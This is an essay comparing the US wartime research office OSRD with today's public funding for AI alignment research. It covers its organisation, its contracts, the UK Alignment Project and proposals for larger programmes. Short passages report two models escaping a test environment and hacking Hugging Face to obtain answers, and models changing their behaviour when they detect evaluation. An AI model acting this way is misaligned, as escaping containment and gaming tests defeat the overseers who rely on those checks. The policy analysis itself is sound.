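# Lessons from the US wartime research office for publicly funded AI alignment research

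## The wartime office and how it was organised

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the civilian agency that ran scientific research for the United States' war effort between June 1941 and December 1947. It paid universities and companies to do almost all of the research, under a kind of contract that barely existed before the war. Their work included microwave radar, the proximity fuze, the mass production of penicillin and the early stages of the atomic bomb. OSRD grew out of a smaller body, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which started in June 1940 and became OSRD's weapons branch. Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, headed NDRC in its first year and OSRD throughout.

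Governments that want to fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide, much as Bush did, which problems to fund, whom to pay, on what terms, and who owns the results. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. Evaluation, which overlaps with it, means testing what an AI system can do and how it behaves, especially for dangerous abilities or conduct. Hardly anyone has published on what OSRD's record means for either, so most comparisons are inferences, and they are only as reliable as the historical account they are based on.

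### Research money before 1940

*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) examines how OSRD worked and where its methods might apply today. It reports that before the war the federal government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. The government had supported research in the agricultural colleges for many years, but gave no similar support to physics, chemistry or medicine. Bush (1945) put research spending in 1940 at $31 million for colleges and universities and $309 million for industry and government combined.

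Part of the reason was a dispute over control. Scientists wanted to run their own work, taxpayers could fairly ask how their money was spent, and earlier schemes for large-scale support had stalled on that conflict. *The Academy in World War II*, the National Academy of Sciences' own history, recounts that neither the Roosevelt administration nor the Academy approved one such scheme in 1933. In medicine, the National Institute of Health had a small budget and spent most of it in its own laboratories, and private foundations paid for much of the other medical research. The Army thought its weapons were adequate, and in 1936 its General Staff halved the allocation for research and development.

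When war came to Europe, there was no obvious body to put in charge of American science. The armed services had good laboratories, but urgent routine testing was likely to swamp them as soon as fighting began. The National Academy could advise the government only when a department asked, and a ruling of the Comptroller General required it to find its own working funds for any research it administered. Its president, Frank Jewett, compared it to a doctor waiting for clients. Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968, first published in 1946), the official history of OSRD, adds that the Academy's operating arm, the National Research Council, worked through committees that were often slow.

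The one promising model was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which Congress had set up in 1915. Civilians directed it, the heads of the Army and Navy air forces sat on it, Congress funded it, and it could place a limited number of research contracts with universities. Bush became its chairman in 1939, the year he moved to Washington as president of the Carnegie Institution, a private research body. NACA dealt only with flight, and he wanted a similar committee for every other military problem.

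### One page for the president

Bush worked the idea out with Jewett, who also ran Bell Telephone Laboratories, and with two university presidents, Karl Compton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and James Conant of Harvard. In May 1940 NACA's secretary drafted an Act of Congress for them. Then the German army broke through in France, and there seemed to be no time to pass it. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's close aide, got Bush a meeting with the president on 12 June. Bush brought a one-page proposal. According to Carnegie Science (then the Carnegie Institution), it had six bullet points and Roosevelt approved it in ten minutes.

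NDRC's legal basis was thin. It had no statute of its own and rested on letters of appointment that Roosevelt signed on 15 June and an order of the Council of National Defense that he approved on 27 June. The council was a group of six cabinet secretaries, created in 1916, which Roosevelt had revived only the month before. NDRC's money came from funds that Congress had left to the president's discretion. Some people protested that a small group of scientists had gone around the proper channels to get authority and money. Bush later agreed with them: "That, in fact, is exactly what it was."

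The committee had eight members, and at the start they were also its entire staff.

| Member | Position in 1940 | Responsibility on NDRC |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush | President, Carnegie Institution | Chairman |
| Richard Tolman | Physicist, California Institute of Technology | Armour and ordnance |
| James Conant | President, Harvard | Bombs, fuels, gases, chemical problems |
| Frank Jewett | President, National Academy of Sciences and Bell Laboratories | Communications and transport |
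| Karl Compton | President, MIT | Detection, controls, instruments |
| Conway Coe | Commissioner of Patents | Patents and inventions |
| George Strong | Brigadier general | Army representative |
| Harold Bowen | Rear admiral | Navy representative |

Bush had told Roosevelt that the new body would supplement the services' own research and not replace it. That promise made it easier for the Army and Navy to accept a civilian committee with its own money. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, welcomed the help because he expected procurement work to overwhelm the Army's laboratories.

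### Why contracts

At its first meeting, on 2 July 1940, the committee decided to contract its research out, which Gross and Sampat call a radical move for its time. Planners had also considered a string of large government laboratories, in Washington and elsewhere, staffed from universities and industry across the country. An early draft of NDRC's powers included authority to build and run laboratories, but Bush's group later dropped that authority.

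The main argument against new laboratories was that they would take too long to build. Staffing them would also have emptied university departments that were still training scientists and slowed research in industry. Contracts let people start where they already were, with the equipment they already had. Baxter reports that most scientists liked this, as did university presidents who wanted to keep their staff together. By the end of August 1940 the committee had approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions, which began work before anyone had drawn up the papers. Some problems, radar above all, soon needed large central laboratories, but universities ran these under contract too.

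An OSRD research contract paid for work on a stated problem and a final report, but did not guarantee a result. A grant pays for research that the applicant proposes, with fewer duties to the funder. The two can overlap. Gross and Sampat cite the description of OSRD's agreements as "part contract and part grant", since the government was buying research rather than a particular device. Baxter drew the line more sharply, insisting that the scientists were "hired to hit an assigned target" and were not receiving aid for pure science. Both descriptions seem fair, because the government set the problem and left the researcher a good deal of freedom over method.

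OSRD also paid overhead, which was new. Overhead, now often called "indirect costs", is the cost of buildings, administration and services that can't be tied to one project. In an interview for The Harvard Gazette's *U.S. innovation ecosystem is envy of world. Here’s how it got started*, Daniel Gross explained that firms and universities were putting their own facilities and sometimes their best people on national problems, and some would not do so without complete compensation. He said the aim was for contractors to make "no gain, no loss".

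### What changed in June 1941

NDRC placed more than 200 contracts in its first year, but that year also exposed the limits of its charter. It could show that a device was feasible, but then had to hand it to the Army or Navy for engineering development, the stage between a laboratory result and something a factory can make. According to the National Academy history, this stage "lagged badly". Nobody had clear responsibility for coordinating NDRC's work with research in the services or at NACA. Military medicine was outside NDRC's remit, although disease had killed more soldiers than battle in nearly every earlier American war.

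Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8807*, signed on 28 June 1941, created OSRD inside the Executive Office of the President. The order covered "creating, developing, and improving" the means of defence, so the agency could now carry a device well past the laboratory stage. It also added medical research, under a new Committee on Medical Research (CMR). The National Research Council had already set up medical committees at the services' request but had little money to give out. Bush hesitated to take medicine on, partly because he thought medical men unusually prone to feuds, and agreed only once he was sure Roosevelt would back him in any fight with other agencies.

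The third change was the source of money. Congress now funded OSRD through appropriations, although the order still allowed the president to allocate funds to it. Appropriations were more secure than the president's discretionary fund, but they made the agency dependent on the congressional calendar, which caused trouble almost at once. In July 1941 the annual appropriation acts were late, and MIT's trustees agreed to guarantee half a million dollars towards the salaries of key people at its radar laboratory. When that looked too little, John D. Rockefeller Jr. personally guaranteed another half million. Congress soon voted the money, but a programme with less wealthy backers might have lost staff.

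A less obvious change was that NDRC lost the powers it had held in its first year. Under the 1941 order, the committee could only advise and recommend contracts, and the director had the power to sign them.

### How the parts fitted together

Bush, as director, reported directly to Roosevelt. He oversaw the two committees, NDRC under Conant and CMR under A. N. Richards, a pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Roosevelt appointed the chairman and three other members of each. The Army and Navy named members to both, the Public Health Service had a seat on CMR, and the president of the National Academy and the Commissioner of Patents kept their seats on NDRC. Committee members received expenses but no pay for this work.

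Each committee split its subjects among divisions, and most divisions had sections, each with its own chief. NDRC began with five divisions. In December 1942 it broke them up into smaller units, and by the end of the war it had nineteen divisions, along with panels on applied mathematics and applied psychology and a few special committees. CMR had six divisions: medicine, surgery, aviation medicine, physiology, chemistry and malaria.

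Radar shows how the levels connected. In 1940 Compton, whose division covered detection, set up a section on microwaves under Alfred Loomis, who ran a private laboratory. The section worked out what it wanted, and NDRC placed a contract with MIT, which opened the Radiation Laboratory that November. As the work grew, the section became Division 14, one of the two largest in the agency. Specialists in the sections shaped most proposals, working with officers who knew the problem in the field. The full committee voted on them at weekly meetings, and Bush made the final decision, immediately if the matter was urgent. CMR, by contrast, mostly waited for laboratories to send in proposals and had National Research Council committees review them, which makes it closer to a modern grant programme.

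An Advisory Council, chaired by Bush, sat alongside the two committees. Its other members were Conant, Richards, one representative each from the Army and Navy, and the chairman of NACA. It had no research budget. Its job was to share information between the separate research programmes and prevent duplicated work. Irvin Stewart, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, ran the business side and shared with Bush the authority to sign contracts. Other offices handled exchanges with Allied governments and, later, draft deferments and the posting of scientists to combat theatres.

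### Money, contracts and people

Nobody planned for the size OSRD reached. In June 1940 Bush suggested over breakfast that the first year might cost $5 million, and some of those present thought this very high. A few weeks later he asked for $10 million and got $6.5 million. Gross and Sampat give a budget of $6.2 million for 1940–41, $39.6 million for 1941–42 and $142.5 million for 1942–43. By mid-1946 the total had passed $536 million, over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The Library of Congress' *The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) Collection* gives a lower figure of $450 million by the end of the war. The earlier cut-off may explain some of the gap.

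Counts of contracts differ too. Gross and Sampat's count of over 2,500, compiled from the agency's records in the National Archives, is preferable to the figure of about 2,200 that also circulates. The lower figure may leave some categories out, since the groups that Gross and Sampat list separately (1,500 contracts from NDRC, 570 from CMR and roughly 100 for atomic research) add up to about 2,170. The Harvard Crimson's wartime report *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research* put the contractors at about 205 industrial organisations and 124 academic institutions.

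The usual figures for OSRD's peak staff, both from Stewart, are 850 full-time paid employees and 1,500 people when part-time and unpaid staff are included. The agency was small compared with the work it paid for. The Radiation Laboratory, a single contractor, employed more than 4,000 people at its height, and tens of thousands of scientists worked on OSRD projects across the country.

### What came out of it

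The Radiation Laboratory produced over 150 distinct radar systems, for uses ranging from night fighters to aiming anti-aircraft guns. These systems depended on the cavity magnetron, a British invention that a scientific mission brought to Washington in autumn 1940. Another group built the proximity fuze, a radio set small and tough enough to be fired inside a shell, which it set off near the target. NDRC's contractors also developed rockets, submarine detection gear, and incendiaries that included napalm. NDRC and then OSRD ran the research on atomic fission until the Army took it over in 1943. CMR supported the mass production of penicillin, influenza vaccines and the malaria drug chloroquine. By Gross and Sampat's count, the work led to almost 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents, and the researchers wrote more than 10,000 technical reports as well as 2,500 scientific journal articles.

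### Who wrote the history

Insiders wrote the three fullest accounts of OSRD. Stewart published the administrative history in 1948. Baxter, the president of Williams College, was OSRD's official historian, and Bush wrote the forewords to the original edition and the 1968 paperback of Baxter's history. Bush's memoir followed in 1970. Gross and Sampat, drawing on the historian Daniel Kevles, warn that such authors had their own policy agendas in memorialising the agency.

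In July 1945, with OSRD still running, Bush urged the government to create a permanent research agency that civilians would control and Congress would fund directly, with universities keeping control over how they did the work. The insider histories credit much the same features for OSRD's success. That explanation may well be right, but the people who gave it already wanted it to be true.

The official history seems to understate at least one problem, disputes over jurisdiction. Baxter says that NDRC avoided the disputes that usually surround a new agency in Washington, but Gross and Sampat report that the Naval Research Laboratory regarded NDRC as a competitor and that Bush got his way by lobbying other offices in the Navy. They also report that OSRD's own divisions quarrelled over projects that crossed their boundaries, and that Bush had to end at least one of these quarrels by decree.

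The agency's files also contain less flattering material. Kline and Dexter (2016), in *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices*, found a plan to frighten Japanese soldiers with a glowing balloon in the shape of a demon, and another for exploding light bulbs that an explosives expert judged about as harmful as a firecracker. They also found that by the end of May 1943 OSRD had acknowledged ten deaths in connection with its work. When five scientists died in a collision between two Navy airships during a test, federal compensation law did not cover them, because OSRD worked by contract and universities paid their salaries. In March 1944, nearly two years after the accident, Roosevelt signed a bill to provide for four of the families; the fifth man had insurance.

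The insider books are still often the best source for dates, procedures and the wording of contracts, and Gross and Sampat rely heavily on Stewart. The books are weaker evidence on why OSRD succeeded, or whether another arrangement would have done as well. Bush himself was cautious on that last point, at least by 1968, when he wrote in his foreword to Baxter that it would be a mistake to expect an organisation that had worked once to work again under new conditions and on new problems.

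## Judging whether the wartime model fits public alignment funding

Bush's caution about new conditions applies fairly strongly to alignment, because governments in 2026 fund it very differently from how OSRD funded radar. They spend far less, and companies that build AI partly fund the best-known programme.

### Public programmes in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and funds research, leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. The fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* listed three kinds of support: grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital for companies with alignment products to sell. By February 2026, according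 to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the total had reached £27 million and the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries.

Those grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged roughly £450,000. The UK government's grant notice, also titled *The Alignment Project*, allowed larger awards in some cases and invited applicants from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory. Some winners came from outside AI safety's usual disciplines. The institute cites the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information to controlling AI systems.

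The backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and four technology companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. According to Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, the company said its money would not affect the choice of projects, which AISI oversees. In the 1940s, OSRD paid companies to work on the government's problems, whereas here developers (the companies that train the most advanced AI models) are paying into a public fund that studies problems with their own products. No evidence has emerged that this has influenced any decision, but a fund that hopes for more donations has some reason not to annoy its donors.

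The February announcement promised a second round, which Particle said would come in the summer. By August, AISI had closed applications and thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant schemes. So far, the £27 million looks like a single payment rather than an annual budget.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, committed £59 million to one programme, Safeguarded AI. The programme pays for work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the £59 million with the Alignment Project's opening sum. It also estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight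 in 2024. In September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed Safeguarded AI's funding as open, next to a related programme called Scaling Trust. ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project, so adding the two sums may count some money twice.

Canada takes part mainly through the same British-led fund. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that four Canadian researchers had won Alignment Project money, and that the money for two of the Canadian projects came from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme.

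In the United States, the closest counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, but research money comes from elsewhere. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has long supported academic AI research. *Trust Issues*, an older analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, found that only about 2% of NSF's AI funding went to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and about 6% to robustness. In summer 2026 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called AI Forge, which supporters of federal funding have welcomed as a start.

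### Proposals for a larger programme

Most arguments for more public money begin with a market failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face to get the test's answers. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats the incident as a symptom of such a failure. The group argues that competition pushes companies to invest in stronger models at the expense of reliability research, and that this research is hard enough to slow down even a company that wants to do it. It wants Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act and appropriate money for research programmes.

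In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) argues that companies will fix failures that lose them customers, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. They have less reason to pay for fundamental work on how models acquire unexpected abilities, for protection against theft by foreign states, or for research on failures that arise when many AI agents interact, for which nobody is clearly liable.

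The market-failure argument is weaker for alignment research that developers have commercial reasons to fund. The UK government promotes alignment research partly because it would remove one of the largest barriers to selling AI. If that is right, developers should want to pay for it themselves, and they probably do for methods that improve next year's product. Research on more distant systems is a better candidate for public money because its findings would help a developer's competitors as much as the developer itself.

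Kraprayoon's own plan has much in common with OSRD. DARPA and NSF would lead a consortium of government, companies and universities, and use flexible contracts to avoid the usual delays. A fellowship costing about $40 million a year would support young researchers and hire others for fixed terms to give out small, fast grants. He suggests that agencies could begin without a new law by redirecting 5–10% of their existing AI research money.

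New Lines Institute (2026) proposes a larger sum, $1.5 billion over five years, for "neuro-symbolic" research, which combines machine learning with explicit logical rules. CAISI would set up working groups on how to evaluate such systems. The institute argues that ordinary machine learning isn't reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. Even if that's true, neuro-symbolic systems may not be reliable enough either. The proposal would also commit the whole sum to one family of methods, whereas OSRD usually funded a wider range when the science was uncertain.

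Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, give a reason to err on the high side when deciding how much to spend on research. The standard theory, from the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, holds that markets underfund research because its results are uncertain, because it is hard to buy in small pieces, and because other people can use what one firm has paid to discover. Gross and Sampat add that in a crisis, spending too little is a worse mistake than wasting money by spending too much, because the losses may grow until no one can contain them.

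The economist Charles Jones has tried to quantify this for AI. He starts from the $10 million that US agencies generally use as the value of a statistical life (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026), so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum summary of his paper, gives his conclusion as annual spending of 1% to 8% of US GDP. The low end is about $290 billion.

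In a March 2026 study, the policy research organisation RAND used break-even analysis to test whether plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs could justify a major national investment, according to a summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026). Break-even analysis works out the least a programme would have to achieve to be worth the money, rather than predicting what it will achieve. In a rough version using Jones's figures and a US population of about 340 million, a $10 billion programme would break even if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all Americans by about three in a million.

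That is a very low bar, but the calculation only shows what a reduction in risk would be worth. People disagree about whether $10 billion would buy one. Gross and Sampat note that OSRD had to ration people more than money. If alignment has the same shortage, a sudden large budget could mostly raise the salaries of researchers who already work on the problem.

### The Manhattan Project or OSRD

People who want a bigger effort tend to call for a "Manhattan Project", after the Army's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, but not all of them are proposing safety research. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task.

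The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) had a different aim. It proposed compelling the leading developers to disclose their plans and cooperate on safety research. The government would build data centres cut off from outside networks, where companies would have to train and test their riskiest models. Outside scientists would get large models to study, and agencies would get a platform for training their own. The paper also called for the government to spend several billion dollars training models far stronger than companies could then afford, including potentially dangerous ones, to learn about such models years before they reached the market.

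This last element makes the plan a programme for advancing AI as well as controlling it. The author accepted the danger and argued it was better to catch a hostile system under controlled conditions. The Hugging Face incident weakens that argument, because OpenAI's test environment was also supposed to have no internet access. A physically separate data centre would be a stronger barrier, but people would still have to build and run it without mistakes.

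In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, but proposes ways to make such a project less dangerous. These include a board with legal power to block new training runs, agreed thresholds for stopping, and a willingness to give up on building AGI quickly if the evidence shows that nobody can do it safely. She also recommends a separate team for each line of alignment research, since no one knows which will succeed. The project would be centralised like the Manhattan Project, but its alignment research would be organised more like OSRD's portfolio.

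Gross and Sampat think OSRD is often a better model than the Manhattan Project, which had one goal and one customer. OSRD pursued dozens of goals at once, for customers across the armed services and Allied governments. It set priorities centrally but left the work to others, stayed close to the people who would use the results, and often had to persuade them to change how they operated.

OSRD handed its fission research to the Army only in May 1943, when scientists understood the physics and pilot plants were running. General Leslie Groves then turned the research groups into an engineering and production effort. The Manhattan Project therefore followed a research programme that had already worked out roughly what to build. Alignment research does not yet have an agreed design to hand over to engineers, which seems a stronger reason for preferring the OSRD comparison than breadth alone. The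 Manhattan Project was also expensive, with the Foundation for American Innovation putting its cost at $24 billion in 2023 dollars, more than twice OSRD's total spending after inflation.

Some of the best objections to wartime models come from the debate on climate change. David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin argued in 2010 against using the Manhattan and Apollo projects as templates for climate research, as Gross and Sampat report. Those projects aimed to produce a specific technology for a single government customer. New energy technology has to suit many users, most of them private, who have different needs and often own equipment they would have to replace. The research is also spread over many countries, and no one can set common priorities for it.

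Gross and Sampat broadly agree, but reply that part of the objection does not apply to OSRD as a whole, because it did not focus on a single technology and had varied users. They concede the rest, agreeing that the private sector will buy and install most climate technology, that vested interests are strong, and that coordinating the whole world is harder than coordinating the Allies. They conclude that the OSRD approach is probably most useful in acute crises.

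COVID-19 was such a crisis, and Gross and Sampat think the United States copied the wrong wartime programme. Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, was explicitly inspired by the Manhattan Project. It ran trials of several candidates in parallel and built factories before anyone knew which vaccine would work, and it succeeded. But doctors also needed better ways to manage patients, and governments needed tests, contact tracing and advice on keeping schools open. They argue that one agency with an overview of all these problems could have filled some of the gaps. They also point out that the National Institutes of Health, with its established peer review and paperwork, was slow to change direction.

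Their argument is plausible, but no one can test it. They acknowledge that American politics was more divided in 2020 than in 1941. They also acknowledge that the country now has thousands of capable firms and nearly 300 research universities, while OSRD dealt with hundreds of firms and dozens of universities. In 2020, a single coordinator might have been overwhelmed or ignored.

### How alignment compares

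The table extends the comparison to alignment. Its entries for the war and the pandemic rest mostly on Gross and Sampat's account, though several rows do not come from it. The entries in the alignment column are inferences.

| | OSRD as a whole | Manhattan Project | COVID-19 research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Acute and widely accepted | Acute, with fear of a German bomb | Acute, but politically divisive | Disputed, with no known deadline |
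| Breadth of problems | Dozens, mostly separate | One weapon | Dozens, with effort concentrated on vaccines | Many, but closely linked |
| Who uses the results | Army, Navy and Allies | One government customer | Hospitals, firms and the public | A few developers first, then governments and others |
| Who holds the expertise | Universities and companies | Universities, then industrial contractors | Drug companies and universities worldwide | Developers, universities, start-ups and non-profits |
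| Stock of basic science | Mostly sufficient | Incomplete at the start | Strong for mRNA vaccines | Thin |
| Whether success can be observed | Usually, in field tests and combat | Yes, in a test explosion | Yes for vaccines, in trials | Only in part |
| Government's share of spending | Dominant | Almost total | Large for vaccines | Small |

**Urgency.** Gross and Sampat define a crisis as a problem whose losses can spiral unless someone contains it quickly. Alignment may well fit that definition. The Hugging Face attack went on for days without direction from OpenAI, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* lists it among several AI alarms within ten weeks of summer 2026. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that losing control of systems more powerful than people would be irreversible, so there might be no chance to learn from a first failure.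 But alignment lacks the agreement on urgency that made OSRD possible. During the war, the United States drafted more than ten million men, and nearly every scientist had a friend or relative in uniform. In July 2025 AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", but a year later his institute did not expect to repeat its main grant programme in 2026.

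**Breadth.** Alignment research covers a range of problems somewhat like OSRD's, but its problems depend more on one another. Kraprayoon's list of priorities runs from the science of model behaviour to the security of chips and data centres and the conduct of groups of AI agents, and the Alignment Project includes economists and cognitive scientists. OSRD's problems were mostly independent, so the proximity fuze would have worked even if the search for malaria drugs had failed. In alignment, if researchers can't tell whether a model is deceiving them, they can't be sure that any training method has stopped it. A director of alignment research would therefore have less freedom than Bush had to let one division fail and carry on with the rest.

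**Users.** Alignment research has an easier route to its users than climate research does, because only a handful of developers train the most advanced models and would need to adopt a useful method. Government is also a customer. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, treats misalignment as a problem for the national security agencies, and recalls that in 1991 a timing error in Patriot missile software let through a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. But the wartime Army and Navy wanted better weapons and answered to the same president as Vannevar Bush, while developers answer to investors and compete with each other. The Foundation for American Innovation observed in 2023 that companies were not rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that were easier to interpret but performed worse. Kraprayoon would reply that developers have a commercial motive because regulated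 industries won't buy unreliable models. That is probably true for the kinds of unreliability that buyers can see.

In both cases the government has had to look outside itself for expertise. According to Kraprayoon, most of the technical knowledge today is in universities, start-ups and the leading AI companies. AISI has built up more in-house expertise than OSRD tried to, with over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The two cases differ in how much of the field the government can attract. By October 1941 OSRD's work had involved 78% of the country's leading physicists, whose universities had no competing products to launch. An AI developer that lends its best alignment researchers to a public programme gives up some progress while its rivals continue, and independent researchers often can't study the strongest models without the developer's permission.

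**Observing success.** Wartime researchers could usually tell how far they had to go. After the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, they could calculate that the experimental pile would need 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of how far a given model is from being aligned. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites experiments in which models detected that they were under evaluation and changed their behaviour, which undermines the most obvious way of checking. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes tracking how well methods reduce deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task) and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and whether the improvement holds as models grow. These measures are better at revealing that alignment is going badly than at establishing that it has gone well, so a funder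 could more safely use them to stop a project than to declare one finished.

OSRD's budget for 1942–43 was more than four times what all American colleges and universities had spent on research in 1940. With that much money it could redirect whole fields, which no alignment fund can do. Having a small share of research funding may have advantages, since a modest public body can concentrate on questions that companies neglect, but it has to rely on persuasion where OSRD could often just pay for the work.

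Some of these differences look manageable individually, but several involve the same few companies, which are the main users of the research, the main holders of expertise and the source of the problem. No OSRD contractor was in that position.

### When the basic science is missing

Conant, NDRC's chairman, held that the time for basic research is before a crisis. He wrote in 1947 that once the war came, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". OSRD mostly followed this rule and funded applied work. The COVID-19 vaccines likewise drew on what scientists already knew about mRNA.

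Alignment has much less basic knowledge to draw on. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, current interpretability methods explain at best parts of a model's behaviour, and no one has found a defence that reliably withstands attack. There is also no agreement on how hard the problem is. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty of building safe advanced AI could lie "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible". If Conant was right, a crash programme modelled on the OSRD would be trying to apply basic knowledge that does not exist yet.

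One response is to treat the present as the period before the crisis and fund basic research now, through ordinary peacetime grants to people with promising ideas. The Alignment Project has done roughly this. Gross and Sampat end their 2021 paper by asking whether governments can reliably tell which fields to support in normal times to prepare for emergencies. Alignment is unusual because many people have already identified it as such a field. The weakness of this response is that basic research is slow, and there may not be enough time for it.

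OSRD's record suggests that Conant's rule has exceptions. The agency supported fundamental research on atomic fission, despite uncertain timetables, because the possible benefit was so large. Chemists in another OSRD programme tried to synthesise penicillin before they knew its molecular structure, and some of them promised results within months. They did not succeed, and OSRD ended the programme once companies could make enough penicillin from mould, but the knowledge helped other chemists develop important new penicillins in the 1950s. Both examples support funding basic research during an emergency, but only fission gives reason to expect results in time, and physicists had discovered fission before OSRD existed.

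A public programme could reasonably split its money according to how much is already known. Many evaluation tasks would suit an OSRD-style contract today because they have a clear question and a recognisable end. One example is finding out whether a particular model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Work on why models behave as they do, or on whether any method could guarantee the honesty of a system cleverer than its overseers, looks more like the basic science that Conant wanted finished beforehand. Grants suit this work better, because a funder who demanded a final report by a fixed date would usually get one that didn't answer the question.

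Governments have some influence over how fast developers build stronger AI systems, so they may be able to give alignment research more time. Bush and Conant did not have this option, because they could not ask Germany to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse's pause thresholds would use governments' influence to make progress on capabilities conditional on progress in safety. The Foundation for American Innovation thought this hopeless in 2023, arguing that only an implausible worldwide crackdown could stop AGI. But governments would not have to stop AI altogether. If basic knowledge is the bottleneck, even a modest delay could help alignment more than a large increase in its budget.

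### Public money and developers' money

The Alignment Project's £27 million comes to about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift. The Foundation for American Innovation's upper estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, was $200 million. The project's entire first round is therefore less than a fifth of what one company may have spent on training one model, now more than three years old. The gap with NDRC's first-year budget is a little smaller. That budget was worth more than $100 million in today's money, at least three times the Alignment Project's total. But NDRC's budget grew more than twentyfold in the next two years, and the Alignment Project has not yet had similar growth.

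The comparison with GPT-4 is limited because a training run pays largely for computing, while a grant pays largely for people, and £450,000 can fund a small team for a couple of years. The GPT-4 figure also doesn't show how much developers spend on alignment in their own laboratories, which would be more useful to know. If they spend heavily, public grants may add little to the total, although they could still add independence. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, made a similar point when the company joined the fund. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* quotes her saying that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

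The cash totals also leave out support in kind. AISI's scientists advise the projects it funds, and their salaries are a public contribution that the £27 million may not include. Developers also give computing credits directly to outsiders. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models with publicly available weights. Access to a developer's strongest model has no market price, but for some researchers it would be worth more than any of this other support.

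OSRD's penicillin programme is a better guide than radar to what a government can do with a small share of the spending. The drug companies paid for their own work on producing natural penicillin. The government's medical committee, CMR, spent about $2.4 million on contracts, two-thirds of it with a single Boston hospital for clinical testing. It also passed information between the companies, arranged protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate, and helped them get scarce equipment. An alignment fund could aim for a similar role and pay for the independent checking that developers can't credibly do on themselves. But the drug companies had an easier choice, because natural penicillin was a known molecule that none of them could own, and every improvement in production gave them more of something they wanted to sell. Some alignment research will also help developers make a product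 they want to sell, but some will show that a model they have already paid for isn't safe to release.

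## Choosing problems and how many approaches to fund

OSRD's weapons and medical branches found projects in different ways, but both often funded several approaches to the same problem. Doing so worked well when the approaches could fail independently, and much less well when a single mistake affected all of them.

### Two routes to approval

In NDRC, the weapons branch, an idea could come from a scientist inside the organisation, the Army or Navy, or an Allied government. The section responsible for the subject turned it into a proposal with a plan of action, a list of possible contractors, and an estimate of cost and duration. The committee voted on proposals each week, and they then went to Bush for a decision. Gross and Sampat report that a review could be finished within a week.

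In CMR, the medical branch, the laboratory that wanted to do the work usually wrote the proposal. CMR passed it to the National Research Council's Division of Medical Sciences, whose expert committees reviewed it in consultation with Army and Navy medical officers. The division gave each application a letter grade and returned it to CMR with the reviews. CMR usually funded what the division recommended, and Bush gave the final approval. According to the National Academies, the advisory structure eventually grew to 14 committees and 42 subcommittees.

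Gross and Sampat cite a historian's judgement that CMR was the first body to make sustained use of peer review in biomedicine. The National Institutes of Health took over CMR's portfolio after the war, and Hektoen International (2022) traces the agency's current system of outside grants, worth more than $37 billion a year, to the wartime effort.

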